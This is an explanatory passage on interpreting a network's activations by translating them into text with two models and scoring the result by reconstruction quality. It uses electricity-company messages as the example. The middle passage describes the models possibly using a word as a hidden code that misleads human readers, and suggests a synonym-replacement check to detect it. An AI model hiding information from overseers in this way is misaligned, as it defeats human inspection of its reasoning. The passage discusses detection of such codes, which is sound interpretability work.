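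$$1-\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means one no better than the average. This score needs no human labels or predefined groups, so it is possible to calculate it for any input. But training the two models takes much more computation than asking an existing language model for a rule.

A high score shows that the text contains information about the activation, but any statement in it could still be false. Suppose the translation for one of the electricity company's messages is "an elderly customer reports a power cut", but the message doesn't mention age. The word "elderly" may be an invention that the second model ignores, and deleting it would help to detect this. The two models may also have come to use the word as a code for something else, such as a message sent at night, in which case it improves the reconstruction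 but misleads the reader. Replacing it with a synonym would help to detect this kind of code.

A translation also describes a single activation, whereas a rule defines which inputs belong to a group. Someone investigating one strange decision may not know which group to study, and a translation could suggest where to start. If the translation mentions a power cut, the investigator can collect messages that do and don't mention power cuts, write a rule and test it on the network.
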